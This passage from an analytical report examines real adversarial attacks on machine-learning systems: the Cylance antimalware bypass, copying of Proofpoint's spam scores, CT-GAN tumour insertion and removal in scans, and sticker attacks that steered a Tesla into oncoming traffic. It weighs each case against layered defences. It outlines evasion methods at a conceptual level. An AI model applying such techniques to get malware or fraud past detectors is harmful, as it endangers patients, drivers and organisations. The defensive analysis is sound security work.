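An attacker only had to buy the product to get the access needed for preparation. Ashkenazy told the trade publication SearchSecurity, for its article *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week. He and Zini chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get the rival product CrowdStrike, but that was "technically harder". Restricting sales therefore deters someone who has only a week to spend. It would probably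 do little against a criminal group that can pose as a customer or take the software from a machine it has already broken into.

### The hatchway argument applied to files

The bypass did not put a malicious file on anyone's computer. The attacker still had to send an attachment, tempt somebody into a download or break in by another route, and then get the file to run. The bypass can therefore look like one of Raymond Chen's "airtight hatchway" cases.

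The argument is weak when applied to a detector that judges files after they arrive. A malicious file does nothing if the detector blocks it, so an attacker who causes the detector to misread the file gains nearly everything the malware can do.

A narrower version of the argument holds. An attacker who already has administrator rights may be able to switch the detector off or add an exception for their own file. For that attacker, the bypass mainly adds concealment, because a running detector that reports nothing looks healthier than one that has stopped.

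A better objection is that attackers have other ways past a detector. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that building an adversarial input is harder than packing, running malware through a cheap, widely available tool that scrambles its contents. Skylight Cyber agreed that its researchers had always been able to get a particular file past a particular product, but said that each file took time and expertise and that packing brings complications. Its new method was a single, simple treatment that worked on almost any file.

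Because attackers can switch to these alternatives, fixing a bypass prevents less harm than the bypass causes. Suppose a bypass leads to 100 infections a year across a vendor's customers. If the attackers behind 70 of them would have succeeded with packing instead, a perfect repair prevents only 30. An assessor should first estimate the added gain from the bypass, then separately estimate how many attackers would switch, because a control that also stops packed files would prevent all 100.

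### The vendor's reply and the fix

Ashkenazy and Zini did not warn Cylance before publishing on 18 July 2019 because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the lack of notice completely irresponsible. In Chen's cases the finder insists that the problem is a vulnerability and the vendor denies it, but here the positions were reversed. Cylance may have preferred "vulnerability" because it means a single fault that a vendor can repair, while "universal bypass" suggests that the whole approach is unsound.

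According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, Cylance said the technique got past only "one of the anti-malware components of the product" and only in certain circumstances. That may be true, but when Skylight's researchers ran the altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, they found that no other component watched the files' behaviour and blocked them. SonicWall's *Cylance POC*, a guide for customers trying out the software, assigns the response to anomalous activity to a separate product, CylanceOPTICS. A customer who had bought only the antivirus product may therefore have had no later check on how a file behaved.

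Cylance announced a fix on 21 July. The fix added checks for tampering when the software reads a file, strengthened the model to detect when a few features outweigh the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance updated its cloud scoring service first, then the software on customers' machines. In a statement that CERT/CC published on 1 August, Cylance said it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability.

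CERT/CC was more doubtful. It expected the patch to stop the specific material that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough freedom to deceive the detector. It reasoned by analogy with face recognition and self-driving cars, where researchers had deceived similar networks. It acknowledged knowing of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. It advised customers to have a mail server, web proxy or network monitor check files as well.

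On 7 September, five weeks after the "fully remediated" statement, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they couldn't verify this. Home users were clearly worse off, particularly because Skylight published more of its method that day. The unrepaired home edition was probably less useful for preparing attacks on businesses, since its model would have been older than the one businesses ran.

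CERT/CC's note on the Cylance case has no CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability databases use, and its severity ratings are blank. Anyone who estimates how common such flaws are by counting CVE entries will miss this case.

### A mail filter copied from its own scores

The Proofpoint flaw does have a number, CVE-2019-20634, but NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists it under "Incorrect Comparison" rather than under the catalogue entry for adversarial inputs. A search for that entry could easily miss this case too.

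Proofpoint's mail filter wrote its model's scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail systems attach. According to MITRE, researchers sent many emails through the system to collect these scores. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which republishes MITRE's record, identifies them as a team at Silent Break Security, a security company. They trained their own model on the results, used it to learn what earned good scores, and wrote malicious emails that the live system scored well and let through. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a talk at the 2019 DerbyCon conference among its references for the work.

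Copying a model in this way is ordinary machine learning in which the labels come from another company's product. If *x*ᵢ are the emails sent and *s*ᵢ are the scores returned, the researcher fits a model *g* to minimize the average of (*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *s*ᵢ)². If *g* agrees closely enough with the original on new emails, an attacker can test any number of wordings on *g* and send only the best. A score is more useful than a verdict of spam or not spam because it also shows whether a small change moved the email closer to passing.

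Copies of a model are imperfect, which can make attacks built on them less reliable. In an image-recognition study that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks built with incomplete knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks built with full knowledge. Neither NIST's record nor Proofpoint's reply includes a success rate for the emails. A rate far below 33% would be enough for a spammer who sends a million messages, but not for someone with one chance to deceive a finance director.

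Anyone had delivery access, because anyone can email a company. Preparation access depended partly on how the customer had set up its mail. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the scores could get back to a sender in bounce messages, the automatic replies that some mail servers return when an address doesn't exist. Proofpoint recommended rejecting mail for invalid addresses before that could happen, and let customers leave the scores out of the headers.

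Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low. The rating uses the same formula as the one for Windows Hello, with low confidentiality loss worth 0.22 and the other two losses worth 0:

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

Exploitability is 2.22, the same as for the imagined internet attack on Windows Hello. Adding the impact gives 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7. The score includes only a small loss of confidentiality, which fits the leaked scores but leaves out the malicious email that arrives because of them. Including a small loss of integrity would have raised the impact to 2.51 and the score to 4.8, which is medium. Proofpoint's separate adjustment for current circumstances gave 3.5 and reflects the existence of working exploit code.

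Hiding the scores takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the model. MITRE describes a test of Kaspersky's malware detector, which examined files on the user's machine and sent a summary to a model in the cloud. The researchers never had that model, so they scanned a collection of malicious and clean files, labelled each with the detector's verdict, and trained a copy on the labels. They could also take apart the local software to learn which features it measured. Most of the malicious files they built to evade the copy got past the real detector. A vendor who moves a model off customers' machines and hides its scores makes an attacker do more work and gets a chance to notice and limit the queries, but an attacker can still learn from the verdicts.

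### Do the layers fail independently?

Proofpoint's main defence was that the researchers had copied only one part of its system. That part, called MLX, detected spam and did not block viruses or malware. Most customers also ran a newer spam engine, SCSS, whose model changes in real time and differs for each recipient. A separate product, Targeted Attack Protection, was unaffected. Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes.

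Several layers reduce risk greatly if they fail independently, meaning that a message which gets past the first has no better chance than any other of getting past the second. The chance that a malicious message passes both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

and independence means that the last term equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate. Suppose 10,000 malicious emails arrive, the first layer misses 10% and the second misses 5%. With independent layers, 50 emails get through. The same two miss rates are also compatible with this result:

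| | Second layer catches | Second layer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer catches | 8,900 | 100 | 9,000 |
| First layer misses | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Here 400 emails get through, eight times as many, although each layer on its own performs the same as before, so a buyer can't tell from a vendor's separate catch rates which situation applies.

A count from ordinary traffic wouldn't settle the matter either, because adversarial inputs aren't typical of that traffic. Rewording an email to resemble business correspondence could make it less suspicious to every engine that reads the text, but wouldn't affect an engine that checks whether the sender has written to the company before. A better test would send emails built to fool MLX through the whole product as customers run it, and compare the second layer's miss rate on them with its miss rate on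 other malicious mail. If the rates are about the same, the layers are independent for this attack. The testers should then revise their emails based on which ones arrive and measure again, as a real attacker would revise them too.

Proofpoint reported no such measurement in its reply. It argued that nobody can copy SCSS because the engine keeps changing and varies by recipient. That is plausible, but an email written to fool MLX might also fool SCSS without anyone having copied SCSS. The claim is much stronger for malware detection, since rewording a message doesn't change the attached file. But a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details may have no attachment for a malware scanner to check.

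In a phishing case that PromptRiskDB relays from MITRE, attackers fooled a model that looks for web pages imitating known brands, but other components of the same system identified the pages. This is some evidence that layered defences help, but the case came to light because the other components worked. Pages that got past every component would probably not have been recorded, so such cases make layers look more independent than they are. In Skylight's test of Cylance, where the researchers could see everything, no second layer stopped the attack.

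### Why the two cases got different verdicts

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, because such models cost more, make more ordinary mistakes and address attacks that other measures can usually handle. Cylance is one of their exceptions, and they call robust machine learning "one of the only viable options" for it because selling the product to home users gives anyone enough access to work out the attack. They recommend no special measure for Proofpoint, because the researchers who attacked its model hadn't attacked the rest of the detection system.

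The reason they give for Cylance is sound. Elsewhere in the paper they dismiss attacks made with full knowledge of a model as generally impractical, because an attacker who has stolen that much information can usually do something easier. But when the vendor installs the model on every customer's machine, the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. Cylance couldn't keep the model to itself because it sold the product as working with or without a connection.

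They also note that Skylight had rediscovered a 2005 attack on spam filters, in which spammers add words typical of honest mail. One of the defences they cite is a network restricted so that adding material can never make a file look more harmless. If *m* is the maliciousness score and *x′* contains everything in *x* plus something more, then *m*(*x′*) ≥ *m*(*x*). Skylight's method only added material, so it could not have lowered such a score. However, the model can no longer count signs of harmlessness in a file's favour, which tends to cause more false alarms, and an attacker can still try to remove or disguise whatever looks malicious. Raff helped to write one of the papers on this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but that doesn't affect the mathematics.

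"One of the only viable options" is still an overstatement. CERT/CC advised makers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and Skylight argued for the same combination. Signatures or rules could have caught some of the altered files without a robust model, and Raff and colleagues concede that other techniques could have helped. Their claim that robust methods were part of Cylance's repair is only loosely right, because Cylance strengthened the model against one kind of imbalance and removed some features, and neither change is adversarial training.

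Their verdict on Proofpoint has weaker support. They cite only Proofpoint's own reply, and no independent test, for the claim that other layers were unaffected. They also class the attack as one that would not achieve a real attacker's goals, but a spammer's goal is to get spam delivered, and MLX was a spam-detection engine. Proofpoint wrote that the "vast majority" of customers also used the newer engine, which implies that some didn't, and those customers had good reason to act. Even for the others, "no special measure" is slightly misleading, because Proofpoint recommended a change of settings.

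Both verdicts depend more on the deployment than on the model. A company that runs Cylance behind a scanning mail server and separately monitors what programs do needs a robust detector much less than a home user who runs Cylance alone. A Proofpoint customer whose only spam filter is MLX is closer to the home user's position.

### Evasion in practice, and what catches it

We can infer little about current products from Cylance's 2019 model or Proofpoint's. People still try to fool such classifiers, but most probably don't copy a model first. Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a summary of a student project for Proofpoint, says the company's classifiers "often face attacks" that alter an email while keeping it readable. PromptRiskDB repeats MITRE's rating of model evasion as "realized", meaning it has occurred outside research, but the category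 also includes deepfakes used against identity checks. In 2025, Raff and colleagues noted a lack of observed cases in the wild of attacks with full knowledge of a model, which they attributed to the difficulty of such attacks.

Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2019-20634* gives the flaw an exploit prediction score of 0.023, or a 2.3% chance that somebody exploits it in the next 30 days. That is higher than the score for about 85% of scored flaws. The figure deserves little weight in either direction, because such predictions rely on past attacks that somebody recognised, and an email that is merely worded to get past the filter leaves little to recognise.

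Language models have made it easier to prepare attacks. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, tested a classifier that missed 0.3% of unaltered phishing emails. It missed 12% when a language model rewrote the emails in polished business prose. Adding harmless wording without rewriting the emails raised the miss rate to only 4.1% or 1.0%, depending on where the words went. A poster about one experimental classifier is weak evidence about commercial filters, but the attacker in this test needed neither a copy of the model nor its scores. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) reported that current language models can analyse endpoint security products well enough to produce usable evasions.

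Vendors have responded partly by training on such inputs. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* says the company generates large numbers of altered malware samples and trains its models on them. The company claims this makes detection significantly more effective. CrowdStrike now employs Raff, and its approach matches his advice for detectors that run on customers' machines.

Changing the model often also helps, because an attacker's preparation loses value once the model it targeted is replaced. Raff and colleagues describe even quarterly retraining, which is slow, as a significant barrier. A detector that runs for years without an update, once a selling point, gives an attacker those years to use whatever they find. But an attacker who bought a copy usually receives the updates too and can test again.

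Among later controls, behavioural monitoring addresses Skylight's kind of attack most directly. It tracks what a program does after it starts, such as reading stored passwords or encrypting hundreds of documents, and adding harmless material to the file doesn't change that behaviour. Monitoring and the file classifier should therefore be fairly unlikely to fail together. But monitoring acts late, when some damage may already have happened, and attackers can study the monitoring software in advance too.

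Application allow-listing checks each program before it starts and runs only those the organisation has approved. It can identify each approved program by a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Cylance's list of trusted programs instead recognised programs by their resemblance to known examples. With exact fingerprints, a malicious file gains nothing by containing material from a trusted program. Allow-listing helps less when an attacker misuses an approved program. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, which is much easier for a shop's tills than for a team of software developers.

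Mail has no equivalent of an exact list, since companies need to hear from people who have never written to them. Hiding scores and limiting queries, which PromptRiskDB lists among MITRE's measures against copying, slow an attacker down but don't detect attacks by themselves. An attacker who only has a message rewritten doesn't need the scores. The most dependable control against fraudulent requests comes after the filter, when an employee phones the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. This will usually stop the fraud even if the filter let the email through.

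## Medical images and sensor readings altered before a model reads them

A model that reads medical images usually gets them from a hospital's or clinic's own equipment, so an outsider would have to break in before altering them. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, were more concerned about people who already work in the health system, because these insiders can alter images they produce themselves.

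Their demonstration used a photograph of a harmless mole, which a classifier labelled benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added a faint, calculated pattern that a person wouldn't notice, the classifier labelled it malignant with 100% confidence. The example came from an earlier project, described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, in which Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. They attacked all three successfully, both with full knowledge of each model and with images prepared on a separately trained model of the same design. They argued that medical images suit an attacker because clinics take them with standard positioning and exposure, so an alteration doesn't have to survive changes of angle or light.

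Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote mostly about financial motives. They described medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. A common form is upcoding, billing for a more expensive service than the one provided. Many insurers had begun to ask for images or text as proof. If an insurer ran a picture of a mole through a classifier before paying for its removal, a dishonest clinic could alter the picture. A company testing a drug could alter scans taken after treatment so that a regulator's software measured an improvement. To help a patient, a doctor might even choose words or billing codes that get an opioid prescription past an insurer's risk model. Finlayson was less worried about doctors manipulating cancer diagnoses because, as he says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), "There's way more effective ways to kill a person."

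In 2019 the team knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, but it found milder versions of the same behaviour. For patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject claims that combine it with obesity. Every code on such a claim is true, so it is hard to distinguish good billing practice from manipulation.

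### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues considered an intruder who alters a patient's scan before a radiologist sees it. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to make convincing fake images by competing with a second that learns to tell them from real ones. Their software cut a small cube out of a three-dimensional lung scan, filled in the middle to fit the surrounding tissue, and pasted the cube back. A version trained on large nodules added lumps that looked like cancer, and another trained on tiny harmless nodules replaced real tumours with healthy-looking tissue.

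The fit with the surrounding tissue mattered. When the team simply pasted in tumours from other scans, a radiologist identified all ten fakes but also mistook three of ten real tumours for fakes.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them. A screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 read the same scans. The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The table shows how often each reader gave the diagnosis an attacker would want.

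| Reader | Tumour added | Tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, not warned | 89 of 90 readings | 81 of 90 readings |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Radiologists, warned | 60% | 87% |

These are the study's counts by patient. Its summary gives slightly higher figures for removals, 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the model. It also gives a second pair of figures for the warned radiologists, 70% and 90%, which match an average that includes the model as a fourth reader. The percentages in the last row are rough because each is based on only 15 readings. The warning helped with added tumours but hardly with removed ones, and it also made the radiologists suspect genuine scans.

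The faint pattern on the mole fools only the model, and a dermatologist still sees a harmless mole. The altered CT scan shows a tumour that everyone can see, so the radiologist and the model both correctly describe a false picture. A robust model would be little help there, just as a better face matcher doesn't stop a replayed picture of the laptop's owner. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a model and human readers on adversarial breast images. More than two-thirds of the fakes fooled the model, according to AuntMinnie's *tampered medical images can fool both ai and radiologists*.

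### How the team reached a hospital's scans

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network that links the scanners to a central server and to the radiologists' screens. Mirsky and colleagues tested one with the hospital's permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. Connecting it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

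They then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner's workstation sent the images over the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted them but left the contents readable. Within ten minutes the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

The need for access lowered the risk very little at this hospital. But the team tested only one hospital, and they didn't show the whole attack working from scanner to diagnosis, because the radiologists read scans from a public research collection while the hospital test used a dummy. An attacker may also be able to reach some systems remotely. The team found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet, but that doesn't mean anyone could change the data on them.

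### Is it easier to change the medical record?

Raff and colleagues find the idea of altered scans horrifying but impractical. They argue that getting at an image and changing it undetected takes considerably more effort than changing the patient's medical record to achieve the same result. The stolen passwords support their argument, because if any of those accounts could edit records, the intruder in the scanner room could have changed one the same night without using machine learning.

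They class the attack as impractical because they treat it as white-box, which is a weaker argument than the comparison with the record. The 2018 attacks also worked when prepared on a stand-in model of the same design, and CT-GAN needed no knowledge of the screening model. How well the comparison with the record holds depends on who the attacker is.

| Attacker | Access to records | Access to images | What altering the image adds |
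|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Writes them as part of the job | Often takes or orders them | Little, unless somebody else checks the image |
| Clinic billing an insurer | Writes its own | Produces its own | Passes a check that the written claim alone would fail |
| Intruder on the imaging network | Needs a suitable account | Can alter them if nothing protects them in transit | A false diagnosis that a radiologist makes in good faith |
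| Patient making a claim | Normally cannot write to them | May carry copies between doctors | Evidence that is hard to dispute |
| Company running a drug trial | Keeps the trial's data | May handle them before the regulator does | Shifts a result that the regulator's software calculates |

Raff and colleagues are right about the treating doctor, who can write "malignant" in the notes and be believed, and so has no need to alter an image. They are also right about an intruder who wants to cause harm quickly and can do so by, for instance, deleting a drug allergy from a patient's record.

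An intruder who wants a false diagnosis to last has more reason to alter the scan than the patient's record. Record systems usually log which account changed an entry and when, and any doctor who opened the original scan or the radiologist's report could notice that it contradicts the new entry. If the intruder alters the scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist signs a mistaken report, and the scan, report and record all match. Traces may still exist elsewhere, such as malware, a hidden device or an unaltered copy on the scanner's workstation, but someone has to suspect tampering before looking for them. The objection that both changes achieve the "same result" therefore leaves out concealment, which can be a large part of the added gain from altering the scan.

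Even so, hospitals don't yet seem to suffer such attacks. Raff and colleagues attribute this to the attacks taking a lot of effort for little benefit, and note that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. Mirsky and colleagues imagined a variant in which the criminal alters a few scans and charges to reveal which ones, but a criminal who can already lock the whole archive has little need to do this.

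### What insurance fraud would need

A clinic that defrauds an insurer already has access, because it writes the record and takes the image. If the insurer no longer trusts the record alone and also requires an image, changing only the record won't work. The objection that an attacker with access could just change the record is therefore weakest in this case.

The attack still works only if the insurer requires an image and lets a model make the decision, or at least influence it. Where the insurer pays on the billing code alone, upcoding is easier. A clinic that does need an image would probably start by sending a picture of another patient's mole. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues pointed out that an insurer can catch this, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints and software can compare them with the patient's earlier images. A slightly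 altered picture of the right patient would pass that comparison. If the clinic alters images only in borderline cases, a human auditor may not be able to prove fraud, since specialists often disagree about such cases.

As an invented example, suppose a clinic submits claims for 200 unjustified mole removals a year at $300 each. The insurer's model approves 20% of the claims if the images are unaltered and 90% if they are altered. Altering all the images would raise the amount the clinic collects from $12,000 to $54,000 a year, a gain of $42,000. The clinic owns the camera, so its chance of access is 1, and a control that keeps strangers out of its network would save the insurer nothing.

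A patient could also alter their own scan to commit fraud. In an example from Mirsky and colleagues, someone takes out disability insurance, stages an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their scan. The researchers expected such a person to target a small clinic, whose network is often simpler than a hospital's. If the insurer or a court accepts a copy from the patient, the patient doesn't need access to any network. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes the radiologist Mickael Tordjman on the danger of lawsuits over fabricated fractures. Getting the original directly from the hospital is an inexpensive precaution in such cases.

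### Sensors that patients and clinics connect themselves

Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, studied medical devices whose models depend on equipment from other manufacturers. Their main example is a system that recommends insulin doses. A meter measures the patient's blood glucose, perhaps every five minutes, and sends the reading to a phone. The phone passes it to a model in the cloud, which returns a dose for the patient to inject or a pump to deliver. The same software may work with several brands of meter. Hospitals choose and maintain their own scanners, but patients or clinics often connect the parts of these systems themselves, without security training.

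In the study's threat model, the attacker uses a known flaw in a connected part to feed false data to a working model and cause a wrong diagnosis or treatment. A tool called SAMD looks for such routes by listing the technologies named in a device's documents, looking up the ten most recent published flaws for each, and asking a language model which flaws could let someone insert or change data. A language model then outlines how an attack might proceed.

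The researchers applied SAMD to five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One recommends insulin doses, one measures bone density from CT scans, one detects diabetic eye disease, one assesses embryos, and one reads pulse and breathing from video. The tool retrieved 165 flaws and marked 57 as relevant. The researchers checked those by hand and agreed on 36. Fourteen of the 36 had no patch, and three of those 14 were rated critical. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 flaws that the tool had rejected and found none that were relevant, but with a sample that small, a dozen or so of the 108 could still be relevant.

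Nobody attacked a device in this study. A flaw in a compatible image viewer affects only clinics that run the vulnerable version. The flaw counts also don't show which devices are safer. The eye-disease system accounts for 17 of the 36 flaws and the embryo software for one, but the embryo software's public documents name only two technologies.

Two other language models judged the attack outlines, and the reported accuracy of 95.3% is an average across the five devices. Counting each outline equally gives 32 of 36, or 89%. One sample case the researchers used to choose a language model pairs a Linux system with CVE-2019-0708, a well-known Windows flaw. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the output.

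Despite these limits, the study gives a good reason to doubt that access is hard. An attacker can choose the weakest of the connected parts, and the model's manufacturer may not know which parts a patient has. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that part *i* is open to an attacker in a given year, and the chances are independent, then

P(at least one open) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of five parts has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. This is only a rough estimate because the formula assumes the parts are independent, and parts that share a phone or an operating system aren't. Securing only the model's own software can still leave most of the risk in place, because an attacker could compromise one of the other parts.

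An attacker's options depend on which part of the system they can access. Someone who controls the phone may be able to change the recommended dose before it reaches the patient, and then would not need to deceive the model. Someone who can only alter readings between the meter and the phone needs the model to turn a false reading into a harmful dose. Editing the patient's medical record would not help this attacker much if the system calculates the dose from live readings.

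A false reading of this kind needn't exploit any weakness in the model, which may calculate the dose correctly from the number it receives. A check for sudden, implausible changes would be more useful than a robust model. Finlayson's remark about easier ways to kill a person applies to an attacker who has to stand within radio range of one patient. A flaw in a phone app or cloud service that thousands of patients use is more serious because one attack could affect many of them.

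### Technical controls, and how many hospitals use them

Separating the imaging network from the rest of the hospital removes many of the routes a remote attacker could use. The separation is rarely complete, because doctors in other departments need to see scans and office staff need to schedule them. A locked door might keep somebody from plugging in a device beside the scanner, which network separation doesn't prevent.

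Working encryption between the scanner and the archive would have stopped that device from reading or changing the images. It doesn't protect a scan from malware on the scanner's workstation or in the radiologist's viewing program, where the images are unencrypted.

A digital signature protects the image along more of its route. The scanner computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the file and signs it with a secret key. The viewing program can then check that the file is the one the scanner produced. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed a simpler version, in which the hospital stores a hash when the image is captured and investigators can compare it with the file later. That hash must be stored out of the attacker's reach, because an attacker who can replace both the image and the hash will pass the check.

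Signing an image does little about a dishonest clinic that manipulates the picture before capture. Researchers have fooled image classifiers just by rotating a picture, and a dermatologist can hold a camera at any angle and still produce a photograph with a valid signature. Authenticated sensors have the same limit. A glucose meter that proves its identity to the phone shuts out an impostor, but a meter with faulty or compromised software will send authenticated false readings.

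Few hospitals seem to have used these controls in 2019. The supplier of the tested hospital's PACS, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals didn't turn on encryption because "it is not common practice". Some systems couldn't encrypt at all. The standard file format for medical images already had room for signatures and some suppliers offered them, but the team had never seen a PACS that used them. This evidence is seven years old and comes largely from one supplier. Practice may have improved since, but the 2026 RSNA article still recommends signing images at capture.

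Hospitals change their systems slowly. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a set of diagnosis codes from 1978, although a replacement had existed since 1990. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues cite an estimate that switching cost large health centres up to $20 million each.

Regulators have put most of the new duties on manufacturers. Since March 2023, US law has required the maker of a new internet-capable device to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws, a list of its software components, and evidence of processes that keep the device and related systems secure. The FDA's nonbinding cybersecurity guidance recommends authentication, encryption, logging and checks on the integrity of incoming data. Neither the law nor the guidance requires hospitals to replace old scanners. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to state the minimum security measures their software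 needs, which leaves hospitals to put them in place.

US health-privacy rules have long required hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. These audit logs can expose an edited record. They are less useful when the intruder has a doctor's password, because the edit is logged under the doctor's name, and they don't capture changes made while the data travels unencrypted over a cable.

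### Clinicians and repeat tests

A clinician's review is a good control against the altered mole image, because the clinician isn't fooled by a pattern that only affects the model. Review works much less well when a fake image also looks real to people. In Tordjman's study, 17 radiologists from six countries looked at X-rays, half of which were entirely AI-generated. Only 41% noticed the generated images without being told. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, against 50% for guessing, and more experienced radiologists did no better. An altered scan of a real patient could be even harder to spot, since most of it is genuine.

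Repeating the test is more dependable, especially on another machine or by another method. A biopsy can show that an added tumour doesn't exist, and a second blood sample can expose a false glucose reading. But a repeat test comes too late to protect a patient who has already had surgery or a wrong dose. The radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study thought about a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. A false diagnosis can do harm even without treatment, since a candidate who believes they have cancer might withdraw from an election.

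Repeat tests are less likely to catch an attacker who removes a tumour from a scan than one who adds a tumour. A doctor who sees signs of cancer orders more tests, but one who sees a clear scan often sends the patient home, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the next routine scan or until symptoms appear. A hospital that can run only a few extra checks could reserve them for patients whose symptoms or blood results don't fit a clear scan.

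## Cars and home cameras that can be fooled from the street

An intruder has to reach a hospital's equipment or network to alter a scan. But a car's camera films a public road, and a home camera often films the path to the front door, so anyone who can stand there can put something in the picture. Researchers have attacked several of these devices both from the inside and from in front of the lens, so we can compare the two routes.

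### Two ways to fool one Tesla

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Model S running software from 2018. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer the car within its lane while the driver supervises. The researchers had found a flaw that gave them full control of the Autopilot computer, so they could feed their own pictures to the neural network (input injection) and read its outputs.

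The researchers first targeted the windscreen wipers. Many cars detect rain with a simple light sensor, but Tesla used a camera and a network that estimates the probability of water on the glass. They altered a picture until this estimate rose from 0.01 to 0.82, although a person could hardly see the difference. When they fed the picture in, the wipers started moving very fast.

Nobody can adjust every pixel that a camera records of a real scene, so that picture was useless outside the computer. The researchers instead put a television in front of the car and used the car's responses to find a pattern that had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

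In the more serious lane tests, the researchers first tried to make the car lose sight of a lane line. They succeeded with injected pictures and with patches on a real road, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. They concluded that the network was good at recognising damaged or partly hidden lines.

The researchers then tried to make the network detect a lane line that wasn't there. Three tiny marks in an injected image were enough for it to report a lane with high confidence. In a physical test, a few small stickers at an intersection led the self-steering car into the oncoming lane. The researchers described only one road layout and gave no success rate. CERT/CC, which cites the work, specifies that the attack works on a closed road course.

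Control of the computer also let the researchers steer the car with a wireless gamepad, without limits when it was parked or in cruise control at high speed and with restrictions in other modes. An attacker who can do that gains almost nothing by injecting a false picture to deceive the lane recogniser. The person with the stickers has no other influence over the car, so all the harm they can do comes from deceiving the lane recogniser.

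### Why the patch closed only one route

Tesla fixed the flaw behind the first route in its 2018.24 software release. The patch stops an outsider from writing to the path between the camera and the neural network. It doesn't stop the sticker attack, because the stickers reach the network through the camera lens, and the car needs the camera to drive itself. To close that route, Tesla would have to change the model or how the car uses its output.

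The patch probably makes preparation harder, since the researchers used control of their own car to test pictures. But they stressed that the wiper and lane attacks do not require breaking into the target car. An attacker could also prepare on a car that still has the old software, or watch the dashboard display, which shows the lanes the car has recognised.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its findings. Tesla pointed to security updates from 2017 and 2018 for the software flaw and said the research had never affected a customer. It said that drivers would not meet a television in front of the windscreen and that the wiper result was not a safety issue. It said the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. Tesla also said the report did not qualify for a reward under its bug bounty programme,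 according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*.

The reply about the wipers seems fair, because wipers on dry glass do little harm. The reply about the stickers is weaker. A driver's ability to take over is a real control, but it limits the harm after the misreading and depends on the driver noticing in time, and a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds.

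### Production cars since 2019

Researchers fooled Tesla's car and at least one other from outside that year. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, made without knowledge of the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions.

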